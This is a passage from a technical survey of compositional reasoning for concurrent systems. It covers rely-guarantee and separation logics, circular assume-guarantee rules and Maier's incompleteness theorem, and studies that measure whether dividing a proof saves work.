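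This avoids much of the state explosion. Ten threads with 100 local states each and 100 shared states can have 10^22 joint states. A thread-modular checker considers at most 10,000 combinations of local and shared state per thread, plus the recorded changes. But it doesn't track how different threads' local states are related. In the example with two increments, it has no record that the other thread has already run, so it allows further increments and can't prove that the result is 2. It may therefore raise false alarms, but it doesn't miss real errors.

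*The Ghosts of Empires* (2025) works in the opposite direction, computing Owicki–Gries assertions, including auxiliary variables, from a proof about the interleaved program. This could give people a modular proof even if they couldn't have found the variables themselves, but a tool must first verify the threads together.

### Private and shared memory

Rely and guarantee conditions describe all the memory that threads might change, including parts that only one thread uses. *A marriage of rely/guarantee and separation logic* (Vafeiadis and Parkinson, 2007) gives the example of a parallel Quicksort, in which two calls sort separate segments of an array. In Jones's method, each call must guarantee that it leaves everything outside its segment unchanged. Separation logic needs no such statement, because its connective `*` puts the two segments in separate parts of memory.

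Vafeiadis and Parkinson's combined logic, RGSep, divides memory into a private part for each thread and a part that all threads share. Rely and guarantee conditions cover only the shared part. The parallel rule stays the same except that `P1 * P2` and `Q1 * Q2` replace the conjunctions, so the threads' private memories must be separate, but both threads' assertions can describe the shared memory. Memory can also move between the parts, as when a thread takes a lock and the data it protects becomes private until the thread releases it. Vafeiadis and Parkinson used RGSep to verify a linked list in which threads lock individual nodes and free the ones they remove.

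Xinyu Feng, Rodrigo Ferreira and Zhong Shao developed a similar logic at the same time. According to MPI-SWS's *RGSep/SAGL/LRG*, Feng extended the approach in 2009 so that a proof can hide interference on a separate piece of memory from the parts of a program that don't use it. Iris, a more general logic, has become widely used over the last decade.

It is easy to make mistakes about whether such rules are sound, so researchers have proved their soundness with proof assistants, which check every step by computer. In 2003, Leonor Prensa Nieto proved the basic rely-guarantee rules sound in Isabelle/HOL. *A Generalised Union of Rely–Guarantee and Separation Logic using Permission Algebras*, by Jackson, Murray and Rizkallah, provides an Isabelle/HOL library for building logics like RGSep. Users can apply the library to a new model of memory by proving that the model satisfies a short list of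 algebraic laws.

### When threads see different memory

All these arguments assume that threads see changes to memory in the same order. Modern processors and compilers don't ensure this. For example, if one thread sets x to 1 and another sets y to 1, a third may see the new x and the old y while a fourth sees the new y and the old x.

Lahav and Vafeiadis showed in *Owicki-Gries Reasoning for Weak Memory Models* (2015) that the 1976 Owicki-Gries method is unsound for weak memory, even without auxiliary variables. The method's interference check combines an assertion of one thread with a precondition of another, as if both described the same memory at the same time. They made the check stricter and proved the resulting method sound for release-acquire memory, a well-behaved part of the C++ memory model in which a thread that sees a write also sees everything that happened before it.

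Arlt and Vafeiadis proved that a large part of RGSep is sound for release-acquire memory with its rules unchanged, and checked the proof in the Rocq proof assistant. In one of their examples, one thread writes 7 to x and then 1 to y, while a second thread waits until y is 1 and then reads x. Under release-acquire, the second thread must read 7, and RGSep can prove this. The conclusion of the same RGSep proof is false under a slightly weaker memory model, in which the second thread may still read the old value of x.

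The induction on steps needs a new argument here because a thread may see a write long after another thread made it. Arlt and Vafeiadis attach to each write a condition that held when a thread made the write and that is stable under the writing thread's rely. Any writes a second thread sees in the meantime come from threads covered by this rely, so the condition still holds when the second thread sees the original write.

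Many existing RGSep proofs therefore carry over unchanged. The result does not yet cover moving memory from shared to private, which the linked list needed to free nodes. It also has no rule for auxiliary variables, so it doesn't cover the proof above that two increments give 2.

### Interference that a rely condition cannot describe

The array search is easy because its threads work almost entirely separately. *The Complexity of Interference* (Yatapanage, 2026) studies a much harder case, Ben-Ari's garbage collector, for which Ben-Ari's own correctness proof was wrong. The collector marks every piece of memory it can reach and frees the rest, while the main program keeps changing the links between pieces.

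Suppose the collector has finished with A, which has no links. The main program then links A to C and deletes the only other link to C, which came from B. If the collector now looks at B, it finds no link to C, so it leaves C unmarked and frees it while it is still in use. To prevent this, the main program must mark C after creating the new link and before changing anything else. The collector then finds more marked pieces than before and makes another pass.

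A rely condition compares the memory before and after some steps of the environment, so it cannot specify what must happen in between. Jones and Yatapanage earlier used an auxiliary variable to record which piece the main program still had to mark. This worked, but it put a detail of the main program into the collector's contract.

Yatapanage's new proof avoids this variable in the collector's contract. The collector relies on a property of the set of pieces that it has checked and may not revisit, which is private to the collector. The main program guarantees a more general property, which applies to every set of pieces. If no marked piece in the set links to an unmarked one, then after the main program's steps either the collector can still find any newly linked piece by another route, or the number of marked pieces has grown. This covers the collector's set, so the main program's proof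 never has to mention that set. The new proof also shows that the main program marks more pieces than necessary. Yatapanage has not yet finished checking the proof by computer.

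## When two parts may rely on each other

Jones's parallel rule lets two threads rely on each other's guarantees because threads take their steps one at a time, so one of them would have to break its guarantee first. But many components act at the same time. A sensor measures while the vehicle moves, and both can break their guarantees at the same instant. Between 1981 and 2003, computer scientists worked out when components in general may rely on each other, and found that the resulting rules can never prove every true conclusion.

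### The naive rule

For two components M1 and M2 and two properties P1 and P2, the rule one would like to use is:

```
from      M1 guarantees P1 if P2 holds
and       M2 guarantees P2 if P1 holds
conclude  M1 and M2 together guarantee P1 and P2
```

Abadi and Plotkin, in *A Logical View of Composition*, call the reasoning behind this rule "obviously (and intriguingly) circular". Maier, in *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete* (2003), refutes the rule with a small example. Let M1 and M2 be components that allow every behaviour, and let P1 and P2 be the same property P, which some behaviours violate. Both premises then amount to "every behaviour that satisfies P satisfies P", which is true, but the conclusion that every behaviour satisfies P is false. For example, if P is the property that a vehicle stays within 20 m/s, the rule would prove that two components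 that can behave in any way keep the vehicle within that limit.

The sensor and the controller have the same problem if both bounds refer to the same instant. A vehicle that always travels at 25 m/s with an error of 3 m then satisfies both contracts, because the contracts exclude only instants at which exactly one bound fails.

### One step of delay

Both bounds follow if each component relies only on what the other did earlier. Divide time into short steps, numbered from 0, and suppose the engineers prove these contracts instead:

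- Sensor: the error is within 1 m at step 0. If the speed was within 20 m/s at every step up to n, the error is within 1 m at step n + 1.
- Controller and vehicle: the speed is within 20 m/s at step 0. If the error was within 1 m at every step up to n, the speed is within 20 m/s at step n + 1.

The proof is by induction on the number of steps. At step 0 both bounds hold, because neither contract assumes anything about that step. Suppose both bounds have held at every step up to n. Then both contracts' assumptions have been true so far, so the sensor keeps the error within 1 m at step n + 1 and the controller keeps the speed within 20 m/s at that step. Both bounds therefore hold at every step.

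A vehicle at 25 m/s with an error of 3 m now violates the contracts, no matter when it reaches that state. If both bounds first fail at step 7, both components have broken their contracts, because both bounds held through step 6.

Only one of the two contracts needs a delay. Suppose the error at step n depends on the speed at that same step, while the controller still sets the speed from earlier reports. At step 0 the vehicle is parked, so the speed bound holds, and the error bound follows. At each later step, we can establish the speed bound from the errors at earlier steps, then use it to establish the error bound. If neither contract had a delay, each bound would depend on the other at the same step, and we could not establish either one first.

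The delay is a claim about the components, and someone has to prove it. For the controller, the engineer must show that a wrong report at step n + 1 comes too late to affect the speed at step n + 1. This is plausible for a digital controller, which computes each command from reports it has already received. (In a model with continuous time there is no next step, so the induction needs a different basis.)

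### Counting messages

Jayadev Misra and Mani Chandy published a rule of this kind in *Proofs of Networks of Processes* (1981). Their components are processes that communicate only by sending messages, so Misra and Chandy counted messages instead of time steps. A process meets its contract if its guarantee holds before any process sends a message and, whenever its assumption has held through message k, its guarantee holds through message k + 1.

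For example, suppose two processes send numbers back and forth. The first process starts by sending 0, and each process then adds 2 to every number it receives and sends back the result. Each guarantees that it sends only even numbers, assuming that it receives only even numbers. If the first k messages were even, whichever process sends message k + 1 has received only even numbers, so that message is even too. Messages occur one at a time, so the processes can't both break their guarantees at once.

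The rule also covers larger networks that receive messages from outside. Each process's assumption must follow from the processes' guarantees together with an assumption about the network's surroundings. The network then has a contract of the same form as those of its processes, so it can be a component of a larger network. *Proving safety and liveness of communicating processes with examples* (Misra, Chandy and Smith, 1982) uses the method to build large buffers out of smaller ones. It treats liveness separately, with proofs like those showing that a sequential program terminates.

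In *Conjoining Specifications* (1995), Abadi and Lamport call Misra and Chandy's result the first strong composition theorem they know of. A composition theorem is strong if it can handle circular reliance on safety properties.

### "Never" and "eventually"

In 1993, Abadi and Lamport used a pair of examples to show why it matters whether the properties are safety properties. Two components have a wire running in each direction between them. In the first example, their contracts are:

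- Component 1 never sends a 1, assuming it never receives a 2.
- Component 2 never sends a 2, assuming it never receives a 1.

Each component assumes what the other guarantees. The reasoning is circular, but its conclusion is correct. Neither component ever sends its number, because the first to do so would break its contract.

In the second example, "eventually" replaces "never":

- Component 1 eventually sends a 1, assuming it eventually receives a 2.
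- Component 2 eventually sends a 2, assuming it eventually receives a 1.

Suppose two components have the same contract: if a component eventually receives a number from the other, it eventually sends one back. If each waits for the other's number before sending its own, both meet their contracts, but once connected they wait forever. Circular reasoning from the contracts would therefore lead to the false conclusion that both numbers eventually appear.

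A component that breaks a "never" promise does so at some moment, so we can ask which component broke its promise first. We can't ask this about "eventually" promises, because a component that breaks one by staying idle doesn't do so at any particular moment. In their 1995 paper, Abadi and Lamport call such violations "sins of omission".

The 1993 paper states the general pattern as the Composition Principle. A system has an assumption E and a guarantee M, and each of its components has an assumption Ei and a guarantee Mi. The principle has three conditions:

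1. If every component satisfies its Mi, the system satisfies M.
2. If the system's environment satisfies E and every component satisfies its Mi, then every Ei holds.
3. Every component guarantees Mi under the assumption Ei.

The principle lets us conclude that the system guarantees M under the assumption E. Hoare's rule for running one piece of code after another is a special case. But the "eventually" example also meets all three conditions, so the principle is not always valid. Abadi and Lamport proved that it is valid if E and all the Ei are safety properties. The guarantees may include liveness, but we can use only their safety parts to discharge an assumption, because at any point in the induction we know only that no component has broken its guarantee so far.

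The theorem also requires that only a step by a component can break that component's guarantee, only a step by its environment can break its assumption, and no step belongs to two components. This excludes Maier's counterexample, in which the same property P is both a guarantee and an assumption, because a step that broke P would have to belong to both the component and its environment. The sensor and the controller also can't break their guarantees in the same step. They could still both be wrong from the start, so the theorem treats initial values as the environment's responsibility. For the vehicle, E would have to state that both bounds hold at the beginning.

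Abadi and Lamport also showed that one can usually move the liveness part of an assumption into the guarantee, so requiring assumptions to be safety properties is less restrictive than it sounds. Component 1 would then assume nothing and guarantee that if it eventually receives a 2, it eventually sends a 1. The theorem applies to contracts in this form, but it proves only that both conditional guarantees hold. The two idle components satisfy both guarantees, so the theorem doesn't imply that either component ever sends anything.

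### Holding one step longer

In the 1993 paper, a contract is a plain implication about whole behaviours, "if E then M". Lamport's later note on *Conjoining Specifications* explains the problem with this, which is that the implication allows a component to violate its guarantee first and its environment to violate the assumption afterwards.

Suppose the vehicle reaches 25 m/s at step 3, when all reports so far have been accurate, and the error first exceeds 1 m at step 10. The controller's contract assumes that the error always stays within 1 m. This assumption is false over the whole behaviour, so the controller has met its contract, even though the vehicle was speeding seven steps before the error exceeded 1 m. The sensor has also met its contract, because that contract assumes the vehicle keeps to 20 m/s, and it did not.

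No real controller could take advantage of this, because it would have to know at step 3 that the sensor would fail at step 10. The 1993 theorem is sound because it considers only behaviours that real components could produce, but identifying those behaviours takes a complicated theory. The two implications alone are not enough to prove that either bound holds.

Abadi and Lamport therefore changed the contract itself in 1995. The guarantee now has to hold at least one step longer than the assumption. A behaviour meets the contract if:

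1. M is true of the whole behaviour if E is, and
2. for every n ≥ 0, if E holds for the first n states, then M holds for the first n + 1 states.

With n = 0, the second condition requires M to hold in the first state whatever the environment does. For larger n, it is the one-step delay from the sensor and controller proof. The first condition matters only if M includes liveness. The new contracts allow the same implementations as the old ones, since no component can predict its environment, but both bounds follow from the new contracts by logic alone.

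Steps in which several components act at once can still cause problems. The paper's main example joins two queues, each with room for N items, and shows that they act as a single queue for 2N + 1 items, with the extra item in transit between them. The result needs the condition that different components never change their outputs simultaneously. Without it, the two contracts together allow the first queue to accept an item at the same instant as the second delivers one, while the contract for the large queue allows only one of these at a time. Abadi and Lamport could also have avoided the problem by writing contracts that allow simultaneous changes.

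A second theorem in the paper applies when one starts with a whole system and refines its parts. Suppose two processes compute the greatest common divisor of a and b. One subtracts b from a whenever a is larger, and the other subtracts a from b whenever b is larger. A more realistic version of the first process copies b into a private variable in one step and subtracts the copy from a in a later one. This gives the right result only under the assumption that b doesn't change while a is larger. The assumption holds because, in the simple description of the second process, b changes only when b is larger. The same argument works with the processes exchanged.

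This reasoning is circular, because the detailed second process matches its simple description only if the first process behaves correctly. The theorem shows that the reasoning is still sound, and neither proof has to deal with the details of both processes at once. Abadi and Lamport expected this theorem to be the more useful one in practice. Robert Kurshan and Lamport had used it to verify a multiplier circuit assembled from smaller multipliers, whereas the theorem for composing ready-made components had been applied only to toy examples. In *Composition* (1997), Lamport later called it "rather silly" to prove systems correct process by process.

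### Liveness with an explicit order

Real components do rely on each other for liveness. A client may wait for a reply before it sends its next request, while the server waits for requests. If the client sends request 1 without waiting, the exchange continues forever. Numbering the messages lets us prove this by induction rather than circular reasoning. The server eventually answers request k, and the client eventually sends request k + 1 after receiving that reply.

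Amir Pnueli's 1984 rule for liveness requires the proof to contain an explicit induction step of this sort. Eugene Stark's 1985 rule instead requires auxiliary assertions that break the circularity. Under both rules, the person writing the proof must find the order in which things happen.

*Circular Compositional Reasoning about Liveness* (McMillan, 1999) introduced a rule that uses time steps as the order. Its example is a processor that runs Tomasulo's algorithm, which starts each instruction as soon as its operands (the values it needs) are available, even if earlier instructions are still waiting. Instructions wait in slots called reservation stations, and McMillan wanted to prove that every waiting instruction eventually finishes. An instruction finishes only if its operands arrive, and they arrive only if the instructions that produce them finish.

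An instruction that produces a value always enters the processor at least one time unit before the instruction that uses it. The proofs can therefore use these assumptions:

| To prove, for an instruction waiting at time t | Assume |
|---|---|
| its operands eventually arrive | instructions waiting at time t − 1 or earlier eventually finish |
| it eventually finishes | operands eventually arrive for instructions waiting at time t or earlier |

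The induction is on the time t at which an instruction is waiting. The instruction can then take any length of time, because "eventually" can refer to any moment after t. The method therefore works for liveness, even though there is no particular moment at which a liveness promise is broken.

In general, the rule covers any set of statements that one wants to prove true at all times. For each statement p, one chooses which statements its proof may assume up to time t − 1 and which it may also assume at time t. Assumptions about time t itself must follow an order that never loops or descends forever. In a finite set of statements, this means that every circle of assumptions must include at least one delay. For two components with a delay on both sides, the rule is:

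```
from      M1 satisfies P2 ▷ P1
and       M2 satisfies P1 ▷ P2
conclude  M1 ∥ M2 satisfies "always P1 and P2"
```

Here `P2 ▷ P1` (read "P2 constrains P1") means that P1 holds at each time t if P2 held at every time before t. There are no times before 0, so P1 must hold at time 0 without any assumption. A proof about the two idle components would fail at time 0, because it couldn't show that component 1 eventually sends its 1 whatever component 2 does.

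A premise of this form is an ordinary formula of temporal logic, so a model checker can test it. For the processor, McMillan's tool SMV checked five such problems, each with at most 20 state variables. The whole verification took 3.2 seconds on a 233 MHz Pentium II, and it covers any number of registers, reservation stations and execution units. It depends on fairness conditions, which require the circuits that allocate resources never to leave an instruction waiting forever.

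In *Formal Verification of McMillan's Compositional Assume-Guarantee Rule*, Rushby (2001) checked the two-component rule with the proof assistant PVS. The proof is a short induction on time, although other groups had apparently spent months on similar attempts without success. Rushby was interested in the rule because of the Time-Triggered Architecture, a design for safety-critical electronics in which several computers share a network. The computers can synchronize their clocks only if they agree on which of them are working, and they can agree on that only if their clocks are synchronized. Forbidding circular proofs would leave no natural way to verify such a system. But the system operates in rounds, and synchronization in one round depends on the membership agreed in the previous round, which depends on synchronization in the round before that.

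### True conclusions that the rules miss

*On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning* (Namjoshi and Trefler, 2000) gives simple examples of true conclusions about a composed system that these rules cannot prove.

In one example, two components juggle four tokens. Component 1 has the hands l1 and r1, and component 2 has l2 and r2. At every step each token moves one place around the circle l1, r1, l2, r2 and back to l1. All four hands start full, so they stay full, and l1 and l2 always hold tokens. To prove this with McMillan's rule, we would have to show that component 1 keeps l1 full as long as l2 has been full. But the next token for l1 comes from r2, and we haven't assumed that r2 is full. The premise is false, so we can't apply the rule, even though there is a delay and the conclusion is true.

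Abadi and Lamport's 1995 rule for refining the parts of a system fails on a different example. One process keeps copying y into x. A second process keeps setting y to true and clears it only when x is true. Together they make x true again and again. To prove this about the first process, we need to assume that y is true again and again. That is a liveness property, but the rule allows only safety assumptions.

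Namjoshi and Trefler's own rule adds an auxiliary assertion for each component, H1 and H2:

```
from      M1 satisfies (P2 ∧ H2) ▷ (H1 ∧ (H2 ⇒ P1))
and       M2 satisfies (P1 ∧ H1) ▷ (H2 ∧ (H1 ⇒ P2))
conclude  M1 ∥ M2 satisfies "always P1 and P2"
```

Suppose all four properties (H1, H2, P1 and P2) held at every time before t. The first premise then implies that H1 holds at t, and the second implies that H2 does. Since H2 holds at t, the first premise also implies that P1 holds at t. Likewise, since H1 holds at t, the second premise implies that P2 does. In the token example, H1 is "r1 is full", H2 is "r2 is full", and both premises are true. For the process that copies y into x, the missing assumption can be the auxiliary assertion H2.

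Namjoshi and Trefler proved that this rule is complete, meaning that whenever the conclusion is true, some H1 and H2 make both premises true. If the assumption about the outside world concerns only variables that the two components share, H1 and H2 need not mention any others. In their proof, H1 is the assertion that the shared variables behave in a way that M1 could produce, and H2 is the same assertion for M2. These assertions may be nearly as complicated as the components, in which case splitting the proof saves little.

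Completeness in this sense also doesn't require circular reasoning. *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning Methods* (Namjoshi and Trefler, 2010) considers a one-way rule in which M1 guarantees some H, and M2 guarantees the desired property assuming H. This rule is complete too, because H can be a full description of M1. The paper also shows how to turn a circular proof into a one-way proof and back. Circular rules are therefore mainly a convenience that lets people write contracts matching how designers already think about components that exchange requests and acknowledgements.

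### Maier's theorem

Three years after Namjoshi and Trefler presented their complete rule, Maier proved that no such rule can exist, under a different definition of completeness. In Maier's framework a rule has premises, a conclusion and a side condition. For the sensor and the controller, the premises could be the original contracts and the side condition could be that both contracts also hold with a delay. The definitions are as follows:

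- A rule is circular if its premises alone don't imply its conclusion.
- It is sound if the conclusion is true whenever the premises and the side condition are.
- It is complete if the side condition is true whenever the premises and the conclusion are.
- It is compositional if no premise involves both components at once, and the side condition combines a finite number of yes-or-no tests that each involve at most one component. (The tests may also involve the properties.)

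The theorem is that no circular assume-guarantee rule can be sound, complete and compositional all at once if the range of possible components is rich enough. When components are modelled as sets of behaviours, this condition holds as soon as a component can be in at least two different states.

The proof is a counting argument, which we can illustrate with the vehicle. Let P be the property that the speed stays within 20 m/s and the error within 1 m. P is both the assumption and the guarantee of every component. Each component K1, K2, K3, ... allows every behaviour that satisfies P, plus one bad behaviour of its own. In K1's bad behaviour, the vehicle always travels at 21 m/s with an error of 2 m. In K2's, it always travels at 22 m/s with an error of 3 m, and the pattern continues for the later components.

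The premises are true for any pair of these components, since every behaviour that satisfies P satisfies P. If we connect K4 and K7, each rules out the other's bad behaviour, so the conclusion is true. If we connect two copies of K7, K7's bad behaviour remains, so the conclusion is false. A sound and complete rule therefore needs a side condition that is true exactly when the two components are different.

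Suppose that the side condition includes three yes-or-no tests of the first component. There are only eight possible patterns of results, so at least two of the components K1 to K9 must have the same pattern, say K4 and K7. The side condition then has the same truth value for K4 joined to K7 as for K7 joined to K7, because the first components have the same test results and the second components are identical. But it has to be true for one pair and false for the other. With more tests, the same argument works with more components.

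These components are artificial, but Maier showed that the theorem also covers rules in practical use. These include McMillan's rule for two components, which uses the `▷` operator, and a rule for circuits that requires the components to have separate outputs. Both rules have side conditions that can be checked one component at a time, so both miss cases in which circular reasoning would have been safe. Complete rules exist if we give up compositionality. A trivial one uses the conclusion itself as the side condition, and Maier's doctoral thesis contains a more useful one. But these rules require examining the components together, which people split the proof to avoid.

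Namjoshi and Trefler's theorem doesn't contradict this, because it uses a different definition of completeness. They start from a true conclusion and ask whether any auxiliary assertions would prove it, which Maier calls backward completeness. In Maier's own definition, the contracts are fixed, and a rule is complete if it applies whenever those contracts and the conclusion are all true. Maier also showed that any sound, compositional, circular rule that is complete in Namjoshi and Trefler's sense must use auxiliary assertions, which someone has to find.

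A carmaker that buys the sensor and the controller with finished contracts is in the situation Maier's theorem describes. If the rule doesn't apply, the vehicle may still be safe. To prove that it is, someone has to work out what else each component should guarantee, as with the tokens in r1 and r2, and then ask the suppliers to prove it.

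## The cost of dividing a proof

Dividing a proof takes extra work, because someone has to choose the parts and find assumptions under which each part's proof succeeds. Lamport argued in *Composition* (1997) that this work usually gains nothing. Since then, researchers have automated much of it and measured what dividing a proof saves.

### Lamport's objection

To prove the vehicle safe without contracts, we look for an inductive invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every step of the system preserves. If the invariant includes both bounds, the proof has two main cases, one showing that the sensor's steps preserve it and one showing that the controller's steps do.

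With contracts, we prove that the sensor keeps the error within 1 m as long as the speed has stayed within 20 m/s. This proof repeats the first case, and the proof of the controller's contract repeats the second. We also have to write and discharge two assumptions. Lamport concluded that even at best, a divided proof contains exactly the same steps as a direct one, plus the extra work of handling the assumptions.

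Lamport also found the approach unnatural. A mutual exclusion algorithm keeps two processes from using the same resource at once. In a later note on *Composition*, he remarks that nobody designs one by writing each process separately and hoping they will exclude each other. The designer needs the invariant, a condition that covers all the processes.

Lamport doubted that dividing proofs would help with large systems either. In his experience, a proof's length is proportional to the length of the system's description times the length of the invariant, and the invariant grows in proportion to the description, so proof length grows with the square of the description's length. One published caching algorithm took 50 lines to describe, while a real computer's cache protocol took 1,900, so he expected the protocol's proof to be about 1,500 times as long as the algorithm's.

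This rule favours division only if the invariants get shorter too. If we cut a description into ten equal parts, and each part's invariant is a tenth as long as the original, each part's proof should be a hundredth as long, and all ten together a tenth. But Lamport pointed out that when processes communicate, the invariant for one process has to include the other's variables, so it may not shrink much.

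Lamport made two exceptions. Dividing a proof is worthwhile if the parts are small enough for a model checker, because then a computer does most of the extra work. It is also unavoidable for a component that people want to use in several systems, since its designer can't know what the rest of each system will be. He doubted that the second case would matter in practice within 15 years, because engineers rarely verified even the systems they were building.

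### Paulson's reply

In *Mechanizing Compositional Reasoning for Concurrent Systems* (2003), Paulson replied that Lamport had mostly discussed decomposition, or taking apart an existing system. Paulson was interested in building systems from components that already have proofs. He and Sidi Ehmety tried several methods for this in the proof assistant Isabelle.

In a toy example, each component has its own counter and all the components share another. Proving that the shared counter always equals the sum of the others took 15 theorems with very short proofs. In a harder example, processes have conflicting priorities. Proving that each process eventually gets top priority took 30 theorems, plus some general theory about graphs. Only three lemmas dealt with combining the components, and they fitted on one screen with their proofs.

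The largest example was an allocator that hands out a limited number of tokens to clients. Paulson and Ehmety spent months on how to represent the state of a system whose components each have their own variables, a problem that proofs on paper usually ignore. Apart from such problems, they spent most of their time proving properties of the individual components.

These experiments suggest that combining finished proofs can take little work. They don't show that it takes less work than a direct proof, because Paulson did not prove the same systems both ways.

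### Learning an assumption

Lamport's first exception still requires someone to write the assumptions. Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani (1998), in *You assume, we guarantee*, found when they tried the method on large verification problems that success depended critically on constructing suitable simplified models of components. Cobleigh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu (2003), in *Learning Assumptions for Compositional Verification*, showed how a computer could find the assumptions itself. They worked on software for autonomous spacecraft and rovers at NASA, and used a rule without circular reasoning:

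```
from      M1 guarantees P if A holds
and       M2 guarantees A
conclude  M1 ∥ M2 guarantees P
```

For a given M1 and P, there is a weakest assumption that makes the first premise true. It allows every sequence of actions by the environment that cannot lead M1 to violate P. The tool searches for this assumption with L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin developed for learning an unknown state machine by asking questions. L* asks whether particular sequences belong to the machine, and from time to time it proposes a complete machine. A model checker answers both kinds of question:

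1. To answer a question about one sequence, it checks whether M1 can violate P when the environment performs that sequence.
2. When L* proposes an assumption A, it checks the first premise. If the premise is false, A allows too much, and L* receives a sequence that A should exclude.
3. If the first premise is true, it checks the second. If that is true too, the proof is complete.
4. If M2 can perform a sequence that A excludes, the tool tries that sequence on M1. If M1 then violates P, the tool has found a real error. Otherwise A excludes too much, and L* receives a sequence that A should allow.

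The paper's example is a channel with two components. Input receives an item (`input`), passes it on (`send`) and waits for an acknowledgement (`ack`) before accepting another. Output receives the item (`send`), delivers it (`output`) and acknowledges it (`ack`). The property to prove is that `input` and `output` alternate, starting with `input`. Input is M1, so the tool needs an assumption about Output.

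L* first tests single actions. Only `output` causes a violation, because it would come before any `input`. L* therefore generates the assumption that `output` never happens. The model checker rejects this assumption with the sequence `input`, `send`, `ack`, `input`, in which two inputs occur with no output between them. The assumption should have excluded an `ack` directly after a `send`.

After more questions, L* proposes a machine with two states, starting in state 0:

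| State | `send` | `output` | `ack` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | go to 1 | forbidden | stay in 0 |
| 1 | go to 0 | go to 0 | forbidden |

Some entries look odd, such as the one that allows two sends in a row. L* classifies this sequence as safe because Input never sends twice without an `ack` in between, so the sequence can't cause a violation. Input satisfies the property under this assumption. Output only repeats `send`, `output`, `ack`, which the machine allows, so the proof is complete.

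Suppose instead that Output could accept several items before delivering one. It could then perform `send`, `send`, `output`, which the machine forbids. The tool would try this sequence on Input, find that Input can't follow it, and have L* allow it. The tool would then continue the search without reporting an error.

The search always ends. If the smallest machine for the weakest assumption has n states, L* makes at most n − 1 wrong proposals. The tool often finds a proof or an error before L* reaches the weakest assumption.

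### Does division save anything?

Generating assumptions automatically made it possible to test divided proofs on many systems. Jamieson Cobleigh, George Avrunin and Lori Clarke did this in *Breaking up is hard to do* (2008). For each system and property, they tried every way of splitting the system into two parts. They used two verifiers, FLAVERS and LTSA, and made the systems larger by adding copies of repeated tasks.

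The divided method could rarely verify a larger system than the same verifier could handle whole, and when it did, the system was only a few sizes larger. The researchers called the results discouraging. The study covered every two-way split, so a poor choice among those can't explain the results, but splits into more parts might have done better.

Pasareanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues, including Cobleigh, reported more favourable results the same year (2008). In several case studies, using learned assumptions scaled significantly better than checking the whole system. One of their improvements was to start with assumptions about only a few of the actions that connect the components and add others when the proof needed them. Their results show that division can help on some systems, but the exhaustive study suggests that one shouldn't expect it to help on most. Nam and Alur also automated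 the choice of parts in *Learning-based Symbolic Assume-guarantee Reasoning with Automatic Decomposition*.

### Finding two assumptions at once

With the one-way rule, the assumption has to allow everything M2 can do, including things it would never do when connected to M1. The assumption can therefore become very large. Abd Elkader (2016), in *Automated Circular Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, describes what he believed was the first fully automatic method for a circular rule, developed with Orna Grumberg, Corina Păsăreanu and Sharon Shoham:

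```
from      M1 satisfies g2 ▷ g1
and       M2 satisfies g1 ▷ g2
and       g1 ∥ g2 satisfies P
conclude  M1 ∥ M2 satisfies P
```

The first two premises have the one-step delay that makes circular reasoning sound. They imply that g1 and g2 both allow everything the connected components do, which by the third premise is enough for P to hold. Because g1 only has to describe what M1 does when connected to M2, it can be much simpler than M1. Like Namjoshi and Trefler's rule, this rule is complete as long as the tool can search for suitable g1 and g2.

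The two assumptions depend on each other, so the tool can't learn them separately. Suppose the first premise fails because M1 can perform some action after a sequence that g2 allows, but g1 forbids that action. The tool could change g1 to allow the action or change g2 to forbid the sequence, and it records that at least one of these changes is necessary. A SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true, then finds the smallest pair of assumptions that satisfies all the conditions recorded so far. The tool repeats this until the premises hold or it finds a real error.

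Abd Elkader compared the method with L* on 14 versions of four systems, with a limit of 1,800 seconds. These are the largest versions:

| System | Circular: states in g1 and g2 | Circular: time | L*: states in A | L*: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas station, 5 customers | 3 and 3 | 309 s | over 207 | over 1,800 s |
| User interface, 5 event handlers | 2 and 2 | 34 s | 122 | 33 s |
| Client and server, 9 clients | 10 and 2 | 250 s | 2,816 | 725 s |
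| NASA rover, 4 users | 9 and 2 | 1,221 s | over 1,210 | over 1,800 s |

The circular method finished all 14 problems and L* finished ten. The circular method's assumptions were always smaller, but the time it saved varied, and L* was slightly faster on two small problems and on the user interface in the table. The comparison covers only two ways of dividing a proof, so it doesn't show whether either was faster than checking the whole system.

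### Choosing the parts

In *Recomposition*, Dardik, Porter and Kang (2024) compared dividing a proof with checking the whole system. They used TLA+, Lamport's language for describing systems in mathematical formulas, and its standard model checker, TLC. Their tool splits a description into many small parts, combines them into larger groups, and adds the groups one at a time until no violation is possible. It needs no assumptions, and it can sometimes stop before adding every group.

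One example is two-phase commit, a protocol in which a manager asks several databases whether they are ready and then tells them all to commit or abort a transaction. With ten databases, the model checker TLC had explored 48 million states after an hour and still had not finished. Checking the four smallest parts separately took 92 seconds, and a better grouping reduced this to 51 seconds.

Over a larger set of protocols, the results were more even. With groupings chosen by hand, the new tool and TLC were each faster on 14 protocols and tied on five, but the new tool verified 29 protocols and TLC verified 24. The new tool's advantage was mostly on large problems. A version that selected groupings automatically ran four strategies in parallel, one of which was to run TLC on the whole system. It verified 32 protocols, while TLC with four threads still verified 24. Trying both approaches at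 once seems sensible when nobody can tell in advance whether division will help.

### Smaller invariants for smaller parts

TLC can only check two-phase commit for a fixed number of databases. Lamport had in mind the kind of proof that covers any number, which needs an inductive invariant. In *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, Dardik and Kang looked for a separate invariant for each part. Each invariant only has to stay true through the steps of its own part, under an assumption that another part guarantees.

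Dardik and Kang divided two-phase commit into the manager, the network and the databases. An existing search tool, Endive, found an invariant for the whole protocol in 34.8 seconds. For the separate parts, it took 6.1 seconds for the manager, 30.4 for the network and 15.4 for the databases. The divided search was slightly faster if all three ran in parallel, but it took 52 seconds of computing in total. These times exclude the work of dividing the protocol and writing the connecting assumptions, which Dardik and Kang did by hand.

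Their second protocol keeps copies of a MongoDB database consistent. Endive failed on the whole protocol and on two of its three parts, so they wrote the missing invariants themselves. The proof for the whole protocol had 1,686 steps. The proofs for the parts had 61, 123 and 188 steps, a total of 372.

This is weaker evidence than it seems against Lamport's claim that division can't shorten a proof. The three local invariants together also form an invariant for the whole protocol, once one adds the variables that the connecting assumptions use, so someone could have written a direct proof with much the same steps. Division did help people find a simpler invariant. For example, one part guarantees that there is only one leader in each term of office. The part that manages the log can assume this, so its invariant doesn't have to cover how elections work.

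### When machines write the proofs

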